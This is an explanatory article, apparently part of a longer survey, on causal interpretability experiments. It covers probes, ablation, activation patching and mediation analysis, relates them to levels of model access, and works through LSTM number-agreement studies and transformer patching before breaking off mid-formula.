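# Causal experiments on transformers, recurrent networks and closed language models: what each kind of access allows

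## What a causal experiment on a network needs

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text by training on very large collections of it. Their developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover those mechanisms. Some of its researchers do this with experiments in which they change something inside the network, let the rest run, and look at the output. Which experiments they can do depends partly on the kind of network and the available software, but much more on whether the network runs on their own machine or a company's.

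Formally, a language model is a function that takes a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next, written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into the tokens "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). To generate a longer text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the function again. The numbers that determine the function are its weights. Training adjusts them to reduce the gap between each prediction and the token that actually followed. The weights don't change after training, so the same text yields the same probabilities each time, apart from rounding differences.

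The experiments involve three kinds of system. Recurrent networks read a text one token at a time and carry a hidden state forward; the LSTM (long short-term memory network) is the classic design and Mamba a recent one. Transformers, which Millière describes as the architecture of virtually all modern language models, let every position in the text draw directly on all the positions before it. Closed models, such as the commercial versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, are grouped by access, whatever their architecture. The provider keeps the weights, and outsiders send in text and receive text back.

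### The network as a causal graph

A network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats the network as a causal graph. Each activation is a variable, with an arrow to every variable that the network computes from it. Every activation is downstream of the input and upstream of the output. An intervention sets one of these variables to a chosen value and recomputes everything downstream of it.

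A researcher can run a network on the same sentence twice, once as it stands and once with a change, and the difference between the two outputs is the effect of the change on that sentence. Medical trials have to compare groups because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. The weights also give the network's exact causal graph, so researchers don't have to infer it from data. They still have to find out which of its variables carry a given behaviour and what the values of those variables stand for.

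### Probes, ablation and patching

Suppose a researcher suspects that some activations encode the gender of a person in the text. The researcher then has three separate things to find out about them, each with its own method.

To test whether the information is present, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the activations. To test whether the part matters, the researcher ablates it, setting its contribution to zero or to an average value, and checks whether the behaviour suffers. To test what the part's value does, the researcher uses activation patching, which means running the model on one text and replacing an activation with the value it had on another text. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the researcher puts activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome",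 the patched activation carries something that distinguishes the two countries.

A successful probe leaves the other two matters open, for two reasons Millière gives. First, the network may contain the information without using it in its prediction. Second, the probe may have learned the property itself rather than read it from the network, since it trains on labelled examples and a powerful classifier can memorise them or infer the property from irrelevant cues. One way to check for the second problem is to train the same probe on shuffled labels, where it can succeed only by memorising, and compare the scores. This check doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

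Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, compared a probe with an intervention on Pythia-6.9B, an open transformer. They gave the model sentence openings such as "John walked because" or "Sarah walked because", which it continued with the right pronoun every time. At each layer and token position, they trained a linear probe to predict the pronoun's gender. They also trained an intervention at each site to find a single direction in the activations along which swapping values between a sentence with a male name and one with a female name would flip the pronoun. The probe reached 100 per cent accuracy at almost every site, but the swap worked at far fewer. Wu and colleagues conclude that a probe can do well on representations with no causal relevance to the task. The contrast supports this, although a swap confined to one direction could also fail at a site where the model uses gender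 but spreads it over several directions. Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions would then have to confirm.

Ablation and patching can also give different results for the same component. If a component adds the same constant to the output whatever the text, ablating it may ruin the model's answers, but patching it changes nothing because its value is the same in both runs. Patching detects only what differs between the two texts. In the Italy and France example, it can locate where the network represents the country, but it will miss whatever makes the model answer with a city. Ablation results can be hard to interpret because zero may be a value that the activation never took in training, so the damage may come more from the unfamiliar value than from losing the component's contribution.

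### Total, direct and indirect effects

To say how much of an effect runs through a given part, researchers borrow from causal mediation analysis. A mediator is a variable through which a cause has part or all of its effect. Write Y(a, M(b)) for the output when the input is a and the mediator has the value it would take under input b. Let 0 stand for the original input and 1 for the changed one. Then, following the definitions of Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*:

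- Total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
- Direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))
- Indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

Researchers measure the direct effect by changing the input while keeping the mediator at its old value. They measure the indirect effect by keeping the old input and giving the mediator the value it would have under the new input, which is an activation patch. In practice they average both effects over many inputs.

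We can work through a small invented network by hand. Its input x is 0 for one prompt and 1 for another. Between input and output is a single activation, m = 1 + 2x. The output is y = x + m + xm, which might be the log-odds of "he" against "she", or the log-probability of "he" minus that of "she".

| Run | x | m | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Changed prompt | 1 | 3 | 7 |
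| Changed prompt, m held at its old value | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Original prompt, m patched from the changed run | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Changed prompt, m set to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total effect is 7 − 1 = 6. The direct and indirect effects are each 3 − 1 = 2, so their sum is 4, which is 2 less than the total. The difference comes from the product xm, which rises from 0 to 3 when the input and mediator change together, rises only to 1 when the input changes alone, and stays at 0 when the mediator changes alone. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear systems but need not in other systems.

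Some textbooks define the indirect effect in a way that removes the shortfall. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) measures it with the input already changed, as Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)). Here that gives 7 − 3 = 4, which adds to the direct effect of 2 to give the total of 6. The same activation therefore has an indirect effect of 2 if the experimenter patches the new value into the old run, and 4 if they patch the old value into the new run. On the changed prompt, zero ablation lowers the output by 6, while replacing m with 2, its average over the two prompts, lowers it by only 2. All of these figures are correct, so a claim that a component "accounts for" some share of a behaviour means little unless the reader knows which one it is based on.

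The example also shows that a probe can't establish whether m affects the output. Since m is 1 on one prompt and 3 on the other, a probe on m identifies the prompt perfectly. If we delete m from the formula for the output, leaving y = x, the probe does just as well, even though every effect through m is zero.

"Holding the mediator fixed" can mean two things. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he receives a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. If we hold his aspirin at the amount he takes without the drug, which is none, the drug has no effect. Pearl calls the effect measured this way the natural direct effect. If we instead set the aspirin to some positive dose, the drug does have an effect, called the controlled direct effect. When the input to a network changes, holding an activation at its value from the original run gives the natural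 direct effect, and holding it at a constant such as zero gives a controlled one. The natural direct effect is hard to measure in patients because it requires testing the same person under both conditions, but in a network it takes only one more run.

Vig and colleagues applied the scheme to gender bias in GPT-2, an early open transformer. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of 13.1. They measured effects as the proportional change in this ratio, so the total effect for this sentence is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. In log-odds, the ratio rose from about −2.0 to +2.6. Over 2,873 sentences about professions, the average total effect was 112 for the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 for a copy with random weights, so the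 bias comes from training.

So far this needs only output probabilities. To measure the indirect effects, Vig and colleagues had to intervene inside the model, leaving the original word in the input and giving chosen components the values they take under the changed word. They did this with attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions, on a second set of sentences where the change was from "she" to "he". Patching ten of the 144 heads in small GPT-2 had as much effect as patching all of them. The direct and indirect effects also came close to adding up to the total effect. This surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is nonlinear, and the toy network shows that the effects do not always add up.

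### Four operations and a ladder of access

An experimenter may need to do four things: read an activation, overwrite it with a chosen value, rerun the rest of the network, and hold everything else fixed. A probe requires only reading. Ablation requires overwriting and rerunning. Patching also requires reading, since the new value comes from another run. Holding everything else fixed becomes the hard part when the claim is about a route through the network. Path patching, for example, passes a changed value from one component to just one other, while all other recipients still get the old value.

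Levels of access differ in how many of these operations they permit.

| Access | What the experimenter can read | What the experimenter can change | Causal claims within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Generated text | The prompt | Total effects of the prompt, from repeated samples |
| Log-probabilities | Also the probabilities of some next tokens | The prompt | The same total effects, with one run per prompt |
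| Written reasoning | Also the text that the model generates before its answer | That text, if the interface accepts an edited version | Effects that pass through the written text |
| Activations | Also internal values | Those values, if the interface permits writing | Ablation, patching, direct and indirect effects |
| Weights and gradients | Everything | Everything, including the weights | The same at scale, and effects of altering the network itself |

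The lowest level, black-box access, is typical of most current third-party evaluations, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). It still allows real causal experiments, since the experimenter completely controls the prompt. However, estimating probabilities precisely from samples is difficult. For a probability of 2.4 per cent, a thousand runs leave a standard error of about half a percentage point. An interface that returns log-probabilities gives the number directly, though often only for the most likely tokens. *Diff Mining* (2026), which presents a method for comparing a model before and after further training, notes that providers set different cut-offs, and that a list of five tokens may be too short when the two models' lists barely overlap. An experiment on log-odds has the same problem whenever one of its two candidate answers drops off the list.

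Written reasoning does not fit neatly on the ladder. It is output, so reading it shows nothing directly about activations, and Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies in which it failed to match the process that produced the answer. But the model also takes its own earlier tokens as input when it generates the next one. The written reasoning is therefore a mediator outside the network, and because it is plain text, someone without the weights may be able to edit it.

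The next level of access covers two abilities, reading activations and writing them. With an interface that only returned activations, a researcher could train probes but not run patches. Full access to the weights allows both and adds gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an activation changes slightly. Patching ordinarily takes a separate run of the model for each component, which is too many runs for a large model. Multiplying the gradients by the intended changes in the activations estimates the effects of many patches at once. The estimate is exact in the toy network because y is linear in m for a fixed input. In real networks it is approximate and sometimes poor, so it is worth actually running any patch that matters.

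The usual colour terms are of limited help because papers define grey-box access differently. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) defines it as black-box access plus some extra information, such as the probability of the output. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes access to hidden activations and fine-tuning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies the term to a company that deploys someone else's model and has the logs, system prompts and records of tool calls, but may have no log-probabilities. Only the first definition corresponds to a single rung of the ladder.

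### Hooks

On a model that runs locally, researchers read and write activations through hooks. A hook is a function that a programmer attaches to one component of a network, and the software framework (PyTorch, in most research) calls it whenever that component runs. A hook can copy the component's output into memory or overwrite that output before the next component receives it. The run then continues as usual, so everything downstream is recomputed with no extra work from the programmer.

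The pyvene library of Wu and colleagues packages this. The user names a layer, a component, a position in the text and a type of intervention, and supplies a base text and, for patching, a source text. In their standard example, the base is "The capital of Spain is" and the source is "The capital of Italy is", and the library swaps three numbers in an early layer's output at one token. The paper calls it the third token, but the code in the accompanying tutorial, *Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024), counts from zero, so the token is the country name. The difference matters because a model that reads from left to right computes identical activations for both texts before the country name, so a patch at "of" would replace each number with itself.

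Experiments on recurrent networks also need a way to select a single time step. A transformer runs each layer once for a whole prompt, but a recurrent network calls the same component at every token, and an ordinary hook fires every time. An experimenter who wanted to zero the hidden state only at the fourth word would zero it at every word. Pyvene therefore gives each hook a record of the time step and lets it act only at the chosen one. Wu and colleagues write that the plain hooks of earlier libraries fail on any recurrent or state-space model (the family that includes Mamba). General-purpose tools lacked this feature, but researchers who wrote their own code had been changing the hidden states of LSTMs since at least 2018.

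## Grammatical number in an LSTM

English verbs in the present tense agree in number with their subject, as in "the boy greets" and "the boys greet", even when other words come between them. In "The boy near the cars greets the guy", the subject "boy" is singular, but "cars", the noun just before the verb, is plural. A network that reads from left to right can therefore predict "greets" reliably only if it retains the number of "boy" after reading "cars". An intervening noun of the opposite number, such as "cars", is called an attractor. To score a language model, researchers feed it the sentence up to the verb and check whether it gives the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one. They need only output probabilities for this test, but they need interventions to find out how the network retains the number.

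Between 2018 and 2021, several groups studied the same English model, released by Gulordava and colleagues in 2018. It is an LSTM with two layers of 650 units each, trained only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. These studies are now part of the field's history, but they are unusually thorough because a network of 1,300 units is small enough to test every unit in turn.

### How a cell holds a value

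Each unit has a cell value c, which persists from word to word, and an output h, which the rest of the network receives. At word t, a layer computes the following for all its units at once:

- Forget gate: fₜ = σ(U_f xₜ + W_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)
- Input gate: iₜ = σ(U_i xₜ + W_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)
- Output gate: oₜ = σ(U_o xₜ + W_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)
- Candidate value: c̃ₜ = tanh(U_c xₜ + W_c hₜ₋₁ + b_c)
- New cell value: cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ
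- Output: hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here xₜ is the layer's input, which is a vector for the current word in the first layer and the first layer's output in the second. The matrices U and W and the vectors b are weights. The function σ squeezes any number to between 0 and 1, tanh squeezes it to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors unit by unit. The forget gate thus sets how much of its old value the cell keeps, and the input gate sets how much of the candidate it adds.

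Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, worked out how a single unit could use these gates to store the singular number of a subject until its verb. The table below follows their scheme with invented numbers. The cell starts at 0.30 after "The".

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New cell value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
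| boy | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.84 |
| near | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 | −0.81 |
| the | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.79 |
| cars | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.90 | −0.76 |

At "boy" the forget gate is almost closed and the input gate almost open, so the new value replaces the old one: 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × (−0.90) = −0.84. After that, the forget gate is almost open and the input gate almost closed, so only a fiftieth of the strongly positive candidate at "cars" enters the cell. If both gates had been at 0.5 from "near" onwards, the cell would have ended at +0.43, which has the wrong sign. A forget gate of 0.98 preserves two thirds of a value after twenty words, whereas a gate of 0.5 preserves about a millionth.

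The output gate can stay near 0 until "cars", the last word before the verb. If the gate then opens to 0.95, the unit's output is 0.95 × tanh(−0.76) = −0.61. The weights from this unit to the singular verb forms are negative, so this negative output raises the score for "greets".

### Correcting the state with a probe

The earliest of these interventions came from Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*. They first used probes to predict the number of the coming verb from the cell values, outputs and gates of each layer. On the second layer's cell values, the probes averaged 91 per cent accuracy for sentences where the model later preferred the right verb, and 65 per cent where it preferred the wrong one. In the sentences the model got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. This suggested that the model had often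 stored the number badly from the start, so the subject was the place to intervene.

The researchers paused the LSTM after the subject and applied four probes, one for the hidden state (h) and one for the cell state (c) in each of the two layers. They compared each probe's prediction with the correct grammatical number and computed the gradient of the error with respect to the activations. They then changed the activations slightly in the direction that would reduce the error and ran the LSTM on the rest of the sentence.

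One example is "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". The unmodified model gave "suggest" a log-probability of −5.70 and "suggests" −5.75, so the wrong form was slightly more likely. The correction changed these values to −6.44 and −5.69, raising the log-odds of the right form from about −0.06 to +0.75. The log-probabilities of the words before the verb hardly changed.

Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on natural sentences, and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on nonsense variants made by swapping in random words of the same grammatical type. The test set has 41 natural sentences and nine variants of each, so the gains amount to a net of only three natural sentences and 18 of the 369 variants.

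The effect lasted through the sentence. Probes at later words also became more accurate, even on the gates, which the researchers had not changed. Giulianelli and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes had picked up features that the LSTM uses. The results support that, though the study compared the intervention only with leaving the model alone. An equally large change in a random direction would have shown how much the effect depends on the probe's direction. The method also can't repair the model on new text, since the experimenter has to supply the right answer.

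### Ablating 1,300 units one at a time

Correcting the network with a probe's gradient changes many units at once, so it doesn't show whether the network relies mainly on a few of them. Lakretz and colleagues tested this by zeroing each of the 1,300 units in turn, throughout the sentence, and rescoring the network each time. They built the sentences from templates, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The templates ranged from "the boy greets the guy" to sentences with a prepositional phrase and an adverb before the verb.

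Two units in the second layer stood out. Ablating unit 776 seriously impaired number agreement only when the subject was plural, and ablating unit 988 did so only when the subject was singular.

| Example | Unit ablated | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the cars greets | 988 | 87.2 | 54.2 |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 988 | 91.2 | 54.0 |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 988 | 98.7 | 82 |
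| The boys near the car greet | 776 | 92.0 | 48.0 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 776 | 99.2 | 63.7 |
| The boys near Pat greet | 776 | 68.9 | 39.9 |
| The boys near the cars greet | 776 | 99.0 | 78.3 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so when an attractor stands between the subject and the verb, removing one unit often eliminates nearly all of the network's ability. On test sentences from real text, ablating unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, while ablating unit 988, the singular unit, lowered it by less than ten points. Without the templates, the researchers could easily have missed unit 988.

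The recorded gate values matched the scheme in the worked example, with one exception. In both units, the forget gate stayed high and the input gate stayed low between subject and verb, but the input gate had not quite closed at the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps the network with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

The recordings also help answer the usual objection to zero ablation, that the unit may never take the value zero. In the scheme, a singular unit stores a large negative value for a singular subject and stays near zero for a plural one. Setting it to zero in a singular sentence therefore gives it roughly the value it would have had in a plural one, much as a patch would.

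No single ablation did much harm in short sentences such as "the boy probably greets the guy". Lakretz and colleagues found ten more units that encode the number of the most recent noun, whatever its role in the sentence. Ablating all ten together lowered accuracy on the short sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten. When several units carry the same information, ablating one at a time can therefore miss units that the network relies on.

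Something also has to open and close the gates at the right words. Lakretz and colleagues propose unit 1150, whose cell value rises from the subject to the verb and drops immediately afterwards, even when a relative clause separates them. Its weights are exceptionally positive to the forget gates of units 776 and 988, and exceptionally negative to their input gates. A gate computes a weighted sum before applying σ, so these weights show that an active unit 1150 pushes the gates towards keeping the stored number.

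They don't show that the gates depend on unit 1150. In the search, zeroing unit 1150 alone had no effect comparable to zeroing 776 or 988. Ablating it together with the other units that track sentence structure did lower accuracy on most of the sentence types with an attractor, so other units may have the same function. A more direct test would be to overwrite unit 1150 at one word and record the gates of 776 and 988 at the next.

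### Twenty more networks

A pair of special units in one network could be an accident of its training. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) repeated the search in Italian, on an existing LSTM and 19 new ones that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked each network's units by how much damage ablating each one alone caused, then ablated the top one, the top two and so on up to the top ten.

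For plural subjects followed by a singular attractor, ablating two units reduced average accuracy to chance, and every network reached chance with fewer than four units ablated. Ablating more units pushed all 20 networks below chance, which means they chose the singular verb most of the time. The networks apparently default to the singular and use the special units mainly to signal a plural. In 19 of the 20, the gates of the most important unit behaved as they did in the English model. Seven of these networks used a single unit for both numbers, positive for one and negative for the other, while the English model used two separate units. Italian adjectives also agree in gender, and accuracy on gender agreement came close to chance after three ablations.

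If so few units carry number over a distance, the network should be unable to carry two numbers at once. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the units should already be holding the number of "boy" when "farmer" arrives, so the network should fail on the inner verb, "watches". It did fail on such verbs, scoring below chance. Italian speakers made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one but stayed above chance. Anyone with access to the output probabilities could have observed the network's failure, but the internal experiments were needed to predict it and offer a reason for it.

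### Intervening at one word or at every word

Ablating units singly misses any that matter only in combination, and 1,300 units form about 118 billion different sets of four. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, had an optimiser search for the set instead. It learns a mask m, with a 1 for each unit to change and a 0 for the rest, and a vector b of replacement values:

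ĥ = (1 − m) ⊙ h + m ⊙ b

De Cao and colleagues optimised a mask that selects which units to change, so that the network would give the other form of the verb a higher probability with as few changed units as possible. A further penalty discouraged changes to the network's other predictions. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so they trained a continuous approximation and rounded it at the end. They ran the search in two ways, replacing the values at the subject only or at every word before the verb.

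| Replacement | Units changed, on average | Sentences where the preferred verb form flipped | Shift in the network's predictions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the subject only | 5.0 | 88.8% | 0.032 |
| At every word | 3.3 | 99.3% | 0.075 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over all positions in the text. Replacing values at every word works more often but disturbs the network more than twice as much.

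The two searches also found different units. With replacement at every word, the optimiser chose unit 776 in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44 per cent of them. With replacement at the subject only, it chose neither of these, and it chose only units in the first layer. De Cao and colleagues suggest that these first-layer units set up the memory and that other units or cell values then store it.

The LSTM equations help explain why. Their method overwrites the output h, but a unit like 988 keeps the number in its cell c. We can see the difference by intervening on the invented unit from the worked example, assuming that its gates keep their values:

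| Intervention | Cell after "cars" | Output after "cars" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.76 | −0.61 |
| Set h to zero after "near" only | −0.76 | −0.61 |
| Set c to zero after "near" only | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Set h to zero at every word | −0.76 | 0 |

Zeroing a unit's output h in the middle of the sentence has no effect, because the cell c still stores the grammatical number and supplies it when the output gate opens. Zeroing c at the same word erases the number permanently. Zeroing h at every word keeps the number from reaching the verb, even though c stored it throughout. Ablating a unit at every word can therefore show that it matters somewhere in the sentence, but not at which word, or whether the ablation disrupted storing the number or passing it on. Intervening at one word can show when a unit matters, but it can miss the unit if the experimenter picks the wrong word or overwrites h where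 c matters.

De Cao and colleagues' optimiser can also find values that work but that the network might never produce. One of the replacement values it learned for each of units 776 and 988 was −1.00, the edge of the range that h can reach. By itself, a successful flip shows only that these units can control the verb. Lakretz and colleagues' ablations and gate recordings are better evidence that they do so in ordinary sentences.

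The number units seem to be specialised. De Cao and colleagues ran the same search on Vig and colleagues' profession sentences, this time looking for units that switch "he" and "she". It selected none of the units it had selected for verb number.

### The hidden state as a bottleneck

In an LSTM, unlike in a transformer, earlier words affect later ones only through h and c, which in the English model total 2 × 2 × 650 = 2,600 numbers however long the text is. If an experimenter runs the network on two texts, stops both runs after some word, and copies all 2,600 numbers from the first run into the second, the second run will process any further words exactly as if it had read the first text.

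The earlier words affect what comes after the swap only through the state, which makes the state a complete mediator by construction. Few experiments on networks have one. For the same reason, a full swap can't reveal anything that changing the earlier words wouldn't. Someone with only black-box access to an LSTM can produce the same outputs by editing the start of the prompt. The experimenter needs internal access to swap part of the state and find out which part carries the number.

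Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, changed the input and read the state. They gave the English model the second half of long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, preceded by either the real first half or a random passage, and measured how long each unit's activation differed between the two runs. The second half was identical in both runs, so any remaining difference had to come from what the state carried over.

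The difference halved in under three words for about 70 per cent of the second-layer units, and only about 13 per cent took more than seven. Unit 1150 took about seven words and the two number units about three. The difference probably shrank this quickly in the long-range number units because the shared words came after a comma and "and", where a new subject often replaces the old number. When the shared words came after a full stop, most units kept almost none of the difference, so a swap at a sentence boundary would probably change little.

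The bottleneck also makes some experiments harder. Every output in a layer feeds every gate of that layer at the next word, so one changed value soon becomes hundreds of slightly changed ones. Isolating one route would require holding the other units at their old values at each word. The same vectors also hold everything else the network retains from the text, including gender and sentence structure, so swapping the whole state to change the number changes all of that too.

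PyTorch's standard LSTM module makes these experiments harder in practice because it passes the whole text to a fused GPU routine, which combines many operations into one call for speed. The module returns the top layer's outputs for every word and each layer's final h and c, but not the gates or the cell values from the middle of the text. A hook on the module runs only after the last word.

An experimenter who wants to intervene at the third word has to call the module one word at a time and pass h and c back in by hand. Recording or changing a gate takes more work because the experimenter has to write out the six equations in ordinary code, copy in the trained weights, and check that the copy reproduces the module's outputs. Changing the first layer's output before it reaches the second layer at the same word requires the same steps.

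### LSTMs since 2025

Causal work on LSTMs has continued on a small scale, mostly alongside other architectures. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) looks for variables that stand for quantities, rather than grammatical number, in LSTMs, transformers and GRUs, a simpler kind of gated recurrent network. To separate mixed contents, it uses distributed alignment search, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as activation patching in a transformed basis. For the LSTM, the method joins h and c into one vector and learns a rotation that places the variable in a few coordinates. The experimenter swaps only those coordinates between two runs at a single time step, then rotates the vector back. The score is the share of new cases in which the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

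*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) edits such mixtures by adding and subtracting vectors. To change the subject of a sentence from "spy" to "astronaut", it subtracts a vector for "spy" as subject from the encoding and adds one for "astronaut" as subject.

*LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) puts an LSTM-style cell inside a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, then intervenes on the cell during recall. Freezing the cell or closing its output gate degraded the recall answers, but also degraded answers about the current input, which need no memory, so these two ablations couldn't isolate what the cell stores.

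The experimenters got cleaner evidence by replacing each input's cell contents with those from another input. They looked at the cases where both inputs had the same correct answer. If the swapped contents merely disrupted the computation, accuracy should have collapsed in these cases too. It fell by at most 4.5 percentage points in five trained models and by 9.4 in a sixth, so the model uses the swapped contents.

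*xLSTM 7B* (2025) presents a large language model built on xLSTM, a modern successor to the LSTM. Its main component, the mLSTM cell, replaces each unit's single cell value with a matrix C. *Tiled Flash Linear Attention* (2025) gives the update as Cₜ = fₜ Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ kₜ vₜᵀ, where the product of the vectors k and v forms the new entry. A forget gate fₜ near 1 and an input gate iₜ near 0 preserve the matrix just as they preserve a single number. The state also includes a normaliser and a running maximum that keep the values in a workable range. A full swap of the state between two texts would have to include both, in every head and layer, because otherwise the network would scale one text's memory by the other's normaliser.

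*xLSTM-SENet* (2025) explains that in an mLSTM layer, unlike in the older LSTM, the hidden state at one step doesn't feed into the next. Overwriting a layer's output at one word therefore can't change that layer's later memory, only the layers above it. In the older model, unit 1150 appears to control the gates of other units in its own layer, but a similar unit in an mLSTM layer would have to act on a higher layer. There seems to be no published causal study of xLSTM's state that shows whether it handles agreement this way.

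## Verb agreement and indirect objects in transformers

A transformer keeps a vector for every token at every layer, while an LSTM carries a single state. This gives an experimenter many more places to intervene. But later positions take input directly from earlier ones, so information that one patch doesn't change can still reach the output by another route.

### Where an experimenter can intervene

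At each position, the model starts with a vector that encodes the token and, in GPT-2, its place in the text. Each layer then adds to this vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, the model in many of these experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its residual stream is 768 numbers wide.

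From the residual stream at each position, a head computes a query q, a key k and a value v. When position t reads from position j, the head computes:

- Attention weight: aₜⱼ = softmax over j of (qₜ · kⱼ / √d)
- Head output at t: (Σⱼ aₜⱼ vⱼ) W

W is a matrix of trained parameters, and d is the number of entries in the query, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. The softmax turns the scores for all positions up to t into positive weights that add up to 1. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head attends to, and values determine what information it copies from them.

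| Place | Numbers in GPT-2 small | What changing it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after one layer, at one position | 768 | Higher layers at that position, and what later positions read from it in those layers |
| One head's result at one position, before W | 64 | What that head adds to the stream |
| One head's attention weights at one position | One for each position up to it | Where the head reads |
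| MLP neurons in one layer, at one position | 3,072 | What the MLP adds to the stream |
| One head's cached key and value at one position | 128 | What later positions read there through that head |

The cache in the last row stores the keys and values of earlier positions so that the software doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. It is the closest counterpart to the LSTM's state, but it grows with the text. GPT-2 small stores 12 × 2 × 768 = 18,432 numbers per token, or 184,320 after ten tokens, while the English LSTM's state stays at 2,600. Once a position's keys and values are in the cache, changing the residual stream there doesn't affect later tokens unless the experimenter has those keys and values recomputed.

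Suppose the text is "The boy near the cars" and the experimenter wants the model to treat "boy" as plural. The model predicts the verb from the last position, "cars". Patching the residual stream at "boy" after layer 6 changes the information that higher layers can move from "boy" to "cars", but layer 4 may already have moved the singular there. To replace everything the lower layers pass on, the experimenter would have to patch all five positions at once.

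Kallini and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, traced how information about the subject's number moves through the model. They trained GPT-2 small models on altered English, in which each present-tense verb loses its ending and is followed by a separate marker token for singular or plural. They then ran the model on a sentence with a singular subject, replaced the residual stream at one layer and position with that from the plural version, and checked whether the plural marker became more likely than the singular one. Patching at the subject worked up to about layer 3. In later layers, the patch had to be at the last token before the marker. The same shift occurred in two other altered languages, which put the marker four tokens or four words after the verb. Patching only the subject at layer 8 would therefore have made the subject seem irrelevant.

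Patching the residual stream shows where information is but not which component put it there. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, point out that two constructions could produce similar residual streams through different heads, so they also patched heads and MLPs. In sentences like "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" is the object of "liked", the effect of patching Pythia 1B's residual stream at the verb rose sharply around layer 7. By patching heads, they traced much of this effect to three heads in layers 7 and 9, and the same heads stood out across seven constructions of this type.

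An experimenter can also cut a single route by blocking attention between two positions. To do this, they set the score qₜ · kⱼ to minus infinity, so that the softmax gives position j a weight of zero. The head then puts more weight on the other positions, because its weights must still add up to 1. If a head at "cars" gave "boy" a weight of 0.5 and two other words 0.3 and 0.2, blocking "boy" raises those two to 0.6 and 0.4. If the verb still agrees with "boy" when every head from "cars" to "boy" is blocked, information about the subject's grammatical number may have reached "cars" through "near", and ruling that out requires blocking that route too.

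Much current software makes attention weights hard to record. To save time and memory, fused routines such as FlashAttention process the scores in blocks and never store the full table of weights, so a hook on the attention layer can record the layer's output but not how strongly each head attended to each position. The experimenter has to switch to a slower implementation or recompute the weights from the queries and keys. Preventing attention between chosen positions is sometimes easier, since some fused routines accept a mask that specifies which pairs to exclude.

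### Agreement by causal mediation

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied Vig and colleagues' mediation analysis to verb agreement. They built sentences from an extended version of the templates that Lakretz and colleagues had used on the LSTM, with 300 prompts for each of six structures. The intervention swaps the subject for its singular or plural counterpart, such as "author" for "authors". They measured y, the probability of the originally wrong verb form divided by that of the right one, and defined the total effect as the proportional change in y. This works out as:

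Total effect = 1 / (y for the singular subject × y for the plural subject) − 1

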